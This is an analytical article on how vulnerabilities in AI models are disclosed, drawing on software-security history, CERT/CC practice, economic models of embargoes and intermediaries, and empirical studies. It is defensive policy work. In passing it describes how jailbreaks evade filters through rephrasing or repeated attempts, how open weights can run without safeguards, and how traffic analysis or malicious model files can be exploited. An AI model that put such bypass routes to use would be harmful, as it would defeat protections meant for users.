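# Staged Release and Third-Party Intermediaries in Disclosing AI Vulnerabilities

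## How flaws are disclosed, and what is different about AI models

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting security flaws in a product to the people who can repair it and, sooner or later, to the public. Software has had institutions for this since the late 1980s, and the practice now extends to AI models. A researcher may find a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions its safeguards should block (a jailbreak), or a model file that runs malicious code on the computer of anyone who opens it. As with software flaws, the description that lets a developer repair the problem also lets an attacker exploit it.

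Two measures from software security address this difficulty. Staged release gradually expands who knows about a flaw or has access to a model. An intermediary is a third party that checks reports, passes them to every affected developer and coordinates the timing of publication. Both are meant to keep attackers from exploiting a flaw before a fix exists. How well they work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, depends partly on what counts as a fix, which is less settled for AI models than for ordinary software.

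### One disclosure, step by step

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Participants keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

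The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it. The developer makes or maintains the product, and the operator runs it and has to install the fix (CERT/CC's terms are "vendor" and "deployer"). An intermediary may join them, for instance when the developer does not answer or when the flaw affects many developers' products. The attacker is outside the process and may know of the flaw before any of the others do. One organisation can hold several roles, as a cloud company does when it develops and operates a service.

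In a hypothetical case, a small company develops a document viewer that hospitals run on their computers. A researcher finds that a specially prepared file makes the viewer carry out hidden commands.

| Date (2026) | Event | Position of the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The finder discovers the flaw | At risk only if someone else already knows |
| 4 March | The finder reports it and sets a 90-day window, ending 2 June | Unchanged |
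| 13 March | The developer reproduces the flaw | Unchanged |
| 30 March | An attacker discovers the same flaw independently | Open to attack, with no fix |
| 27 April | The developer releases a fix and an advisory | Safe once they install it |
| 28 April | A second attacker works out the flaw by studying the fix | Those without the fix face two attackers |
| 27 May | The finder publishes the technical details | Those without the fix face anyone who can use the details |
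| 30 June | The last hospital installs the fix | Exposure ends |

The report of 4 March would normally include a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the flaw is real. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide by the US cybersecurity agency and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises developers to acknowledge such a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. The developer then validates the report, checking that the flaw exists and ranking it against other work. Before releasing the fix, the developer should let the finder test it, and should search the product for other mistakes of the same class. The guide also warns against silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it, because operators are less likely to install an update when they do not know what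 it is for.

If the company had ignored the report, or if six other viewers had contained the same code, the finder could have turned to an intermediary. CISA, which is itself an intermediary, says that intermediaries serve as the contact point for researchers, assess the flaw, assign it an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and arrange for all the developers to publish at the same time.

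The hospitals are in danger during two periods. For 28 days, from 30 March to 27 April, an attacker can break in and no operator can install a fix. For the next 64 days, until 30 June, a fix exists but some hospitals have not applied it. Schneier (2001), a cryptographer writing in his newsletter, described a graph of danger against time and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and rises sharply when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. A patch reduces the danger but never eliminates it, because many machines remain unpatched.

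Security researchers call the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, describes an earlier delay called the upstream patch gap. When a company builds another company's component into its own product, it must add the component's fix before its customers can install it. Attackers can also learn about the flaw by comparing the old version with the fixed one. AI has made this so quick that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, treats immediate exploitation after a patch as a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attackers' behavior. If so, the finder in the invented case gained little by holding back the details until 27 May, because secrecy mainly helps before the fix comes out.

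### Where the practice came from

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw reported it privately to the developer. CERT/CC was founded in 1988, after the Morris worm spread across the early internet. It became a clearing house that verified reports, alerted developers and published the flaws once a fix was ready. According to Schneier, this arrangement gave developers no reason to hurry. Some developers instead threatened the people who reported flaws, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

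Full disclosure grew out of that frustration. Its supporters published complete details of flaws, often with working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and relied on public pressure to get the flaws fixed. Critics replied that the lists were arming criminals. After the Code Red worm of 2001 exploited a flaw that a security company had described in detail, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response, called the practice "information anarchy". Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, defended it because it gives everyone a chance to close the hole. Schneier agreed, arguing that attackers often know of a flaw long before the developer does, and that developers dismiss any report too vague to prove. These were judgements from experience, unsupported by measurement. The two sides were also closer than their slogans suggest, since Schneier wanted finders to give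 developers a few weeks' notice and condemned distributing easy-to-use attack tools.

Fixed deadlines were a compromise between publishing flaws immediately and waiting for a patch. From October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) committed to publishing reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a standard or the core of an operating system. It would not distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harmed far more people than they helped. It was willing to publish unpatched flaws because finders who saw no responsible channel felt driven to go public on their own.

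Project Zero later settled on 90 days, a period it will cut to 30 by January 2028. Its researchers had previously let developers choose the date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, developers had fixed 95.5 per cent of the 2,131 flaws reported under the deadline before it expired. That rate is high, but there is no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some developers moved its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, which may have delayed fixes for those other flaws.

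### Two dials

A deadline sets when the public learns of a flaw. Staged disclosure controls who is told before and around that date, and how much they are told. The audience can widen from the developer alone to other affected developers, then large operators, then everyone. The detail can increase from the bare existence of a flaw, to its general nature and a way to guard against it, to a full proof of concept. An ordinary private report gives the fullest detail to the developer alone.

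Project Zero has tried nearly the reverse. In July 2025 it began telling the public, within about a week of each report, that a flaw existed. A typical entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the recipient (Apple), the product (macOS Frameworks), the report date (30 October 2026) and the deadline (28 January 2027), without describing the flaw. Companies that build on the product learn that a fix is on its way and can press for it, but they cannot yet protect themselves because they do not know what the flaw is.

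Finders of AI flaws can choose both what to release and who receives it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in how language-model systems pass text from one processing stage to the next, published its method, its scoring rules, and prompts with the dangerous parts removed. Affected providers, and peer reviewers bound to confidentiality, could receive the full transcripts. The paper also offered them a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that lets them confirm the restricted files are the originals without making the files public.

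Widening the audience makes leaks more likely, and CISA's guide notes this risk for embargoes (agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date) as more parties join. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties under embargo, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is included. Schneier saw a similar problem in 2001, when CERT/CC gave developers 45 days but told its paying subscribers at once. If a disclosure has too little detail, however, operators cannot judge their risk, and a reluctant developer can deny that there is any.

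Staged model release is different from staged disclosure, though it often goes by a similar name. In a staged model release, a developer gives a small group access to a model first and the public access later, or never. Staged disclosure limits who receives information about a product that people may already be using. If something goes wrong, a developer can withdraw the first users' access to a hosted model, but no one can take back information that a report's recipients have already read.

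### What it means to fix a model

A software patch usually changes a few lines of code, but a language model has no such lines to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters, or weights, which the developer sets by training on data. The quickest repair is therefore often to add a filter, a separate program that screens what users type or what the model answers. The model itself stays the same, so an attacker who rephrases the request may get past the filter and still produce the behaviour. Retraining changes the behaviour itself, but it costs more and may damage other abilities. The developer can also change the product around the model, for example by removing its permission to send e-mail, or can withdraw a feature or the whole model.

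Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that developers may have to alter a model's architecture or redefine its purpose. They also write that it is hard to tell when a repair is complete, because a model's answers vary by chance and there is no sharp line between an exploited and a non-exploited state. If a jailbreak succeeded in half of all attempts before a repair and succeeds in one of a hundred afterwards, the developer may call it fixed, but an attacker can still get through by repeating the attempt.

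Where the model runs matters as much as the kind of repair. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, so the provider can change it for every user at once. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, and no customer had to install anything. Several other providers declined to act or never replied, and their customers had no fix they could apply themselves. Hosting also makes repairs harder to check. As Cattell and colleagues observe, users cannot see which version they are using, and outsiders can no longer reproduce the flaw once the provider has changed the model.

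With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whoever hosts a model can roll out a fix to all its users, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. App stores and automatic updaters deliver fixes for ordinary software, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) finds no established equivalent for models already in use, and people who run a model offline may never hear that a new version exists. Adding a filter does not solve the problem either, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

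People also build other models from the old version. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models derived from four small open ones. Organisations that reuse such models must decide for themselves whether to deploy, block or patch them, often with an incomplete account of how the supplier made them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one model whose file format can run code when the model is loaded. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 82 applications used it, and people had trained 24 further models from it. The security warning appeared only on the original, and most of the variants had not been scanned. The study establishes a plausible route for an attack but reports no actual attack. It does show that the upstream patch gap exists in AI and that no one is responsible for closing it.

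Before chatbots were in wide use, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) compared flaws in machine learning with ordinary software flaws in *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that fixes for machine learning would be slower, partial and expensive. Their main example was image recognition, where faint noise added to a picture makes a system misread it. The winning entry in a contest to fix this weakness needed extra training on more than a billion images and cut the system's accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent. Altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Cost can also rule out a repair. OpenAI found a bug affecting its GPT-3 model but judged it not serious enough to justify an estimated $4.6 million for retraining.

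Lohn and Hoffman inferred from this that many systems would stay in service with flaws their developers knew about, much as British hospitals still ran unsupported Windows XP machines when WannaCry struck in 2017. Defending against one attack can also make a system more vulnerable to another. When systems are adapted to individual users, a flaw may exist in one copy but not in another, and no single patch will suit them all. They therefore expected the work of protection to shift from developers to users, and urged finders to inform users directly and to suggest ways of limiting the damage where no patch exists.

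It also recommended releasing more proofs of concept, because attacks on machine learning were brittle and rarely worked outside the laboratory. That advice no longer suits language models. A jailbreak is often plain text that anyone can copy and paste, so using it doesn't take the skill needed to write it. Schneier described the same separation of skill from ability in attack tools. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so telling one developer may not be enough. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same point about AI failures in general. This is the strongest reason to use an intermediary such as CERT/CC, which has already received reports about AI systems.

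The predicted shift of work to users has only partly happened. A few providers still control repairs to hosted models, and a finder or an intermediary can contact them privately. Repairs to open-weight models depend on operators whom nobody has listed, and a warning broad enough to reach them all will also reach attackers.

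## Theory: when delay, partial detail and an intermediary should reduce harm

A public warning about a flaw reaches attackers as well as defenders. Whether it does more good than harm depends on what each group would have known without it and how quickly each can act. Lawyers and economists began modelling this problem for ordinary software in the early 2000s. Their models use little or no data, but they identify conditions under which secrecy should help, and some of those conditions differ for AI models.

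### Who learns more from a disclosure

Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explained the disagreement by sorting disclosures into four cases, based on how much each helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
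|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell chosen defenders |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain: publishing changes little | Military: keep secret |

An unrepaired flaw usually belongs under information sharing, because the developer needs the details and an attacker could use them. Staged disclosure and intermediaries are both attempts to get the details to defenders first. The right category can change during the life of a flaw. After a fix comes out, the details mostly help operators decide how urgently to install it.

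Swire argued that computer security differs from military security because attacks are easier to repeat. A hidden trap may well stop the first attack on a military base. Someone attacking a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption method can usually try again easily and learn from each failure, so hidden defences soon lose their value. A hosted chatbot is similar, since a user can rephrase a forbidden request hundreds of times, but its provider can watch for such attempts and close the account, which the maker of an offline program cannot do.

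On this account, disclosure favours defenders when many outsiders use the product and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to install a fix. This closely describes the operators of open-weight models. A hosted model is nearer to the military case, because one company can tell its own engineers what to change. But the argument for openness also depends on disclosure spreading an effective defence. If an open-weight model has no fix, publication can only prompt its operators to stop using it or restrict what it can access.

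The paper drew objections as soon as Swire circulated it. The security blog Shostack + Friends, in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), praised it but noted that its ratings are only "high" or "low", without numbers, so anyone applying the model must estimate how much attackers already know, which is often the point in dispute. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security, because people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. This is a particular problem for embargoes, because those keeping a secret may not notice that attackers have learned it. Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, passed on David Byrden's complaint that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, although supporters of disclosure do not want to reveal every detail.

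A follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, added commercial motives. A company may keep information secret to protect its market position, so a developer's preference for secrecy is weak evidence that secrecy protects users.

### Why AI may favour attackers more than software does

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, and AI researchers argued about the decision in terms borrowed from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought it was too early to borrow those terms. They concluded that whether published knowledge is more useful for attack or for defence varies from field to field. They were writing about AI research that people could misuse, such as a model that writes fake news, so applying their argument to flaws in a model takes an extra step.

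Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge in it and would not otherwise have had it. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". This zone is wider when a publication includes everything needed for an attack, because people with almost no expertise can use ready-made exploit code or a working jailbreak.

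Partial detail should reduce harm because published code mainly helps less skilled attackers, while a scientific insight alone mainly helps those who can write the code themselves. A finder who describes a class of jailbreak but withholds working prompts should keep out many unskilled attackers and still let a competent developer start on a repair, though unskilled defenders will also find the description harder to use. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication often prompts further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply, so the protection may not last.

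Defenders gain from a publication if it tells them something new, more people then work on a solution, a solution exists, and that solution can be distributed easily. Software largely meets these conditions. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand.

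Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the lock, because it exploits social habits. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by telephone relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Automatic detection offers limited help. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that articles that had already passed a detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Screening telephone calls for artificial voices would require surveillance and would flag innocent conversations. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are the most likely to make the same discovery independently. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security.

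Several researchers who released text generators disagreed. Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders need to study the attack. Richard Socher of Salesforce also argued that researchers need access to the tools to guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, pointed out that people who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, including the many with less talent and computing power than a state. The replication is good evidence about capable people, but not about those who could use a finished model and could not train one.

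They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is hard to follow for a finder who expects a rival to publish next week, because waiting may achieve nothing unless the rival waits too. It is easier to follow if an intermediary can bind several finders to the same publication date.

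The argument is only partly persuasive for jailbreaks. Fixes are easier to spread for a hosted model than for ordinary software, but a complete fix is less likely to exist. Open-weight models do badly on both counts. The harm a jailbreak enables, such as a more convincing fraud, is social, so Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism applies directly. This favours reporting such flaws to developers promptly and delaying publication of working prompts. It does not justify keeping a flaw's existence secret, since a bare notice gives attackers little to use. Shevlane and Dafoe also call their analysis preliminary, and they leave out the benefits of openness unrelated to security.

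### How long to wait

A private report protects users only if the developer acts on it, and the developer does not bear all of the losses that delay causes. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT/CC, which sets a protected period before publication, and a developer, which then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, developers usually release the patch later than would be best for society. The body should therefore shorten the period to hurry them, in some cases until the patch and the publication fall on the same day.

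A simplified example with invented numbers shows how pressure from a publication deadline can lower or raise the total cost of a flaw. Suppose that a repair in *t* days costs the developer 900/*t* thousand dollars and that users lose $1,000 a day until it arrives. The total cost, 900/*t* + *t*, is lowest at 30 days, when it is $60,000. A developer that bears only a quarter of the users' losses will minimise 900/*t* + *t*/4 instead and take 60 days, at a total cost of $75,000. Suppose also that publication without a patch raises the users' losses to $9,000 a day. Under a 30-day deadline, the developer will patch on day 30, at a total cost of $60,000, because each further day would cost it more than it saves. Under a 10-day deadline, it will still take 20 days, and the total cost will rise to $145,000.

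A deadline thus works best when the threat of publication leads the developer to fix the flaw in time. A deadline that is too short does more harm than having none. Setting a good one requires knowing roughly how fast the developer can work and how much publication would help attackers. A uniform period, such as Project Zero's 90 days, cannot fit every flaw. Choosing a date is harder when several developers share a flaw, because a date that suits the fastest will expose the customers of the slowest.

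Arora and colleagues also let the developer choose the quality of the patch, and found that a longer period does not always produce a better one. This matters for AI, where a developer could meet a deadline with a filter that blocks only the reported prompt. In another extension, some users can protect themselves with a workaround. The body can then shorten the period further, although total losses sometimes rise because other users have no workaround. If a flaw in an open-weight model cannot be repaired, the threat of publication cannot speed up a repair, and the case for publishing depends entirely on what users can do to protect themselves.

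Releasing a patch also discloses the flaw it fixes. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models developers who release updates, users who decide whether installing them is worth the trouble, and a hacker who tries to exploit the remaining flaws. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when unknown flaws are easy for the hacker to find. This is probably because, when flaws are hard to find, an update reveals one that would have stayed hidden, which harms users who are slow to install it. If so, the case for disclosure gets stronger as AI tools make flaws easier to find.

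### Who should be in the middle

Arora and colleagues assumed an intermediary that acts in the public interest. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked what happens when the intermediary is a for-profit company. Firms such as iDefense had begun to pay people who found flaws and to warn only their own subscribers, whereas CERT/CC paid nothing and warned everyone.

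The model has an intermediary company, an honest finder, an attacker and a population of users, some of whom would lose far more than others in an attack. The finder and the attacker race to discover a single flaw. The intermediary sets a reward for the finder and a subscription fee for the users, and everyone else responds to those prices. After protecting its subscribers, the intermediary can also leak the flaw to the public without safeguards.

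Leaking is profitable because it makes a subscription more valuable. Let *a* be the chance that the finder discovers the flaw during the product's life, and *b* the chance that the attacker does. If the company keeps the secret, subscribers benefit only when the attacker would later have found the flaw independently, which has probability *ab*/2. If the company leaks, subscribers benefit whenever the finder discovers the flaw first, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*/2). If, for illustration, *a* is 30 per cent and *b* is 40 per cent, those probabilities are 6 and 24 per cent. The most profitable fee is proportional to them, so the company can charge four times as much if it leaks. Kannan and Telang's formulas also imply that, at the most profitable fee, only the third of users with the most to lose will subscribe.

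Users almost always fare worse with a company that pays finders for flaws but leaks information about them than with a passive public intermediary. This can be true even when nobody reports flaws to the public body, so the company can be worse than no intermediary. If regulation or the company's own policy prevents leaks, users fare better with the company when few finders would report without payment, because its payments bring in flaws that would otherwise go unreported. When enough finders report voluntarily, users fare better with the public body because it excludes nobody.

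The best arrangement in the model is a public intermediary that pays rewards and warns everyone free of charge, at least while voluntary reports are scarce. Rewards also discourage attackers, who are less likely to find a vulnerability first when finders work harder, but the effect may be small. With the values Kannan and Telang use for one chart, a reward of 10 units raises the finder's chance of discovery from zero to 20 per cent and lowers the attacker's from 7.3 to 6.6 per cent.

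These results depend on generous assumptions about the public body, which never leaks or takes too long. The model includes only one vulnerability, so the company has no reputation to protect for future ones. The honest finder never sells to criminals. The developer is not a player, so the model cannot be used to study how an intermediary affects the speed of repair. Kannan and Telang acknowledge that attacks in their model happen instantly, and they leave empirical tests to others. Their only evidence that companies behave this way is a common belief in the industry that security firms scare the market to raise demand.

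The point about exclusion is more convincing than the prediction of leaks. An intermediary that charges for early warnings earns more when non-subscribers are in danger, even if it does nothing to endanger them. A public body can create the same division between subscribers and everyone else, as CERT/CC did by giving paying subscribers early notice, a practice Schneier criticised in 2001. If a few large AI developers paid for an intermediary and it warned only them, small developers and the operators of open-weight models would get no early warning, like CERT/CC's non-subscribers.

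### How many to tell, and for how long

A simple calculation illustrates how much the risk of a leak grows as an intermediary warns more developers. Suppose the risks are constant from day to day and independent of one another. Let *r* be the daily chance that an outsider rediscovers the flaw, *n* the number of organisations that know of it, and *p* the daily chance that a given one leaks it. The flaw then stays secret for *T* days with probability exp(−(*r* + *n*·*p*)·*T*). The table uses *p* = 0.0001.

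| Daily rediscovery risk (*r*) | Organisations told (*n*) | Secret survives 30 days | Secret survives 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.0005 | 50 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 73% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 64% | 41% |

A daily rediscovery risk of 0.0005 gives a 17 per cent chance of rediscovery within a year, and a risk of 0.01 gives a 97 per cent chance. Estimates for real software flaws vary. When rediscovery is slow, most of the danger comes from telling more people. Telling 50 organisations instead of 5 lowers the chance that the flaw stays secret for 60 days from 94 to 72 per cent. When rediscovery is fast, the length of the embargo matters more. With 5 organisations, halving the embargo raises the chance that the flaw stays secret until it ends from 53 to 73 per cent.

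The calculation omits the benefit of telling each organisation, which is that it can protect its users early. Suppose that five organisations already know, that a sixth could protect its own users at once, and that everyone still unprotected is exposed if the secret gets out within 60 days. With slow rediscovery, telling the sixth reduces the expected number of exposed users only if it serves more than about 9 per cent of those still unprotected. With fast rediscovery, the threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent. When the secret will not last long, it is therefore worth sharing widely with organisations that can act on it. Telling an organisation that can do nothing until someone else supplies a fix only adds risk.

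A shorter embargo also leaves less time to repair the flaw. If the developer needs 45 days, publication on day 30 ends the secrecy before a fix is available, as with the 10-day deadline above. The 73 per cent in the table therefore supports a 30-day embargo only if a fix or workaround can be ready by then.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. CERT/CC warns that even a casual remark about finding something interesting in a product can prompt others to search it. A public notice that names the product but withholds the details could do the same, raising *r* while it informs operators. A second report can also end an embargo even when no attacker knows of the flaw. Codenomicon and Google separately discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, at around the same time. The OpenSSL team took the second report as a sign of a leak and quickly went public.

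### Telling skill from luck

If a developer releases a fix before any attack, good coordination may deserve the credit, or the attackers may simply have been slow. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed a way to separate the two. They reduce each disclosure to the order of six events:

- the developer learns of the flaw (V)
- a fix is ready (F)
- operators have deployed the fix (D)
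- the public learns of the flaw (P)
- an exploit becomes public (X)
- attacks begin (A)

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* narrows the 720 conceivable orders of six events to 70. A developer must know of a flaw before preparing a fix, and the fix must exist before anyone can deploy it. Two further assumptions are that the developer learns of the flaw before the public does or immediately after, and that a public exploit immediately makes the public aware of the flaw.

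CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists twelve preferences about the order of pairs of events, such as a fix being ready before attacks begin. The best order, V-F-D-P-X-A, satisfies all twelve, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, satisfies none. Another of the preferences is that an exploit become public before attacks begin. CERT/CC reasons that attackers have a greater advantage when attacks start before the exploit is public, but this preference is not a recommendation to publish exploits.

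In the invented case of the hospitals and their document viewer, the order of events was V-A-F-P-X-D if the first attacker struck on 30 March and the finder's technical details of 27 May amounted to a working exploit. This order satisfies six of the twelve preferences and ranks 27th on a skill scale from 1 to 62. The private report kept the public from learning of the flaw before the fix, but could not prevent the independent attack.

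CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* estimates how often disclosure would go well by luck alone, treating every event that could come next as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that operators deploy a fix before the public learns of the flaw is 3.7 per cent. The developer must first learn of the flaw, then prepare a fix, and operators must then deploy it. At each step, there is a one-in-three chance that the step happens before either the public learns of the flaw or someone publishes an exploit, which would also make the flaw public. The chance that all three steps do so is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. On the same assumption, the developer knows of the flaw before attacks begin in 75 per cent of cases, and has a fix ready before they begin in 37.5 per cent.

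CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* measures skill as how far the observed frequency exceeds the frequency expected from luck alone, divided by the largest possible excess. If developers knew of flaws before attacks in 80 per cent of cases, the score would be (0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.20. If they had fixes ready before attacks in 80 per cent of cases, the score would be 0.68, because luck alone would produce that outcome in only 37.5 per cent of cases.

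The model's weak point is its baseline, which assumes that attackers and developers act in random order. Each of the 70 possible orders of events also includes an attack, although many flaws never lead to one. A high score may therefore reflect attackers' lack of interest in a product. As CERT/CC acknowledges, the model also records the order of events but not their timing, so a fix deployed an hour before the first attack counts the same as one deployed a year before.

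Hosted AI models change the baseline too. When a provider can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, F and D become a single event, and the baseline chance of deploying the fix before the public learns of the flaw rises from 3.7 to 11.1 per cent. That outcome therefore deserves less credit than it would for software that customers must update. A partial repair is harder to place in the sequence, because someone must decide whether it counts as a fix before a score can be calculated.

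## Statistical studies of software vulnerabilities

The deadline and embargo models require estimates of how strongly developers react to the threat of publication, how much publication helps attackers, and how often others rediscover a flaw. Researchers have estimated all three from records of ordinary software. Their samples are large, but finders chose whom to tell and when, so flaws that took different routes to publication also differed in other ways.

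### Does publication hurry developers?

The best-known study of patch speed is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted the Bugtraq mailing list, and estimated the chance that a developer with an unpatched flaw would release a patch at any given moment. Publicly disclosing the flaw multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For example, a developer with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day has an even chance of releasing one within 69 days, but at 2.5 per cent a day, that falls to about 27 days.

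Developers were also slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not published. This is fairly direct evidence in favour of an intermediary, but the difference has two possible explanations. CERT/CC may have made developers act sooner, through its standing or its 45-day deadline, or it may have taken on the kinds of flaw that developers would have fixed quickly anyway. A statistical model can adjust for recorded differences such as severity, but not for everything that led a finder to contact CERT/CC or led CERT/CC to accept the case.

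The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the four researchers' released data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. The simple curve of how long flaws stayed unpatched seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. Both results could be correct. If finders tend to go public when a developer ignores them, many published flaws will take a long time to patch even if publication shortens each wait. The estimate of two and a half times therefore depends on how well the model separates the effect of publication from the reasons for it.

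### Do attacks rise after disclosure?

Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007. The alerts came from intrusion detection systems that protected 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. These systems compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns that indicate an attack on a known flaw. Earlier researchers had mostly monitored honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers.

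The study compared flaws reported through iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, two companies that paid finders, with flaws reported through channels that did not pay. Both companies were intermediaries of the kind Kannan and Telang had modelled. Of the 1,252 flaws the researchers could match to a signature, attackers exploited 153, or 12 per cent. The table shows how three circumstances changed the rate at which exploitation began. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means half the rate.

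| Period after publication | Flaws exploited | Reported through a paying company | Patch available at publication | Signature available at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study | 153 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 2.38 |
| First month | 74 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 3.17 |
| First week | 39 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 5.70 |

In the first week, attackers began exploiting flaws from the paying companies at about a quarter of the rate for other flaws. That estimate is based on 39 exploited flaws and is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Over the whole study, the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence on the volume of attacks is stronger. Flaws from the paying companies produced about 28 per cent fewer alerts a day, after adjustment for their recorded characteristics. The later journal version of *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* also reports a lower risk of exploitation.

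These findings count against Kannan and Telang's prediction that companies that pay for vulnerabilities would do harm by leaking them, at least as a net effect. They are weaker evidence about intermediaries in general, because the comparison group combined CERT/CC with Bugtraq. That group also included flaws that defenders discovered only because attackers were already using them, which would make the non-paying channels look worse.

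Having a patch ready at publication roughly halved the rate of exploitation over the whole study, which supports holding back publication until a fix exists. Signatures were associated with a higher rate of exploitation. Ransbotham and colleagues take this as some evidence that attackers study signatures to learn how a flaw works. If so, an intermediary that gives its subscribers early protection may also give attackers a partial description of the flaw. But security companies may write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use, which would produce the same pattern without any leak.

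Mitra and Ransbotham later used alerts from the same 960 clients to compare full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which the developer or a security company learns of the flaw first. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they found that full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and exposed more of the clients to them, but did not change the total number of attacks. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, had found a slight fall in the total with full disclosure.

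In a post for the LSE's business blog, the two researchers explained why the total number of attacks did not change. After full disclosure, attacks start sooner but also end sooner, probably because defenders hear of the flaw earlier and put countermeasures in place, after which attackers move on. The researchers do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. However, the same number of attempts could do more damage under full disclosure, because early attempts are more likely to reach unprotected machines. This cannot be tested with the alert logs, which record attempts but not whether they succeeded.

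The effect of full disclosure was also larger in periods when finders reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff must divide their attention. If AI tools keep raising the number of reported flaws, such periods will become normal, and the case for limiting the detail released early will be stronger than it was in 2007.

### How quickly attackers act now

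Attackers have become much faster since those logs were recorded. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. The security company VulnCheck counted 884 flaws first reported as exploited in 2025. About 29 per cent of them had been exploited on or before the day they entered the public catalogue, up from about 24 per cent in 2024.

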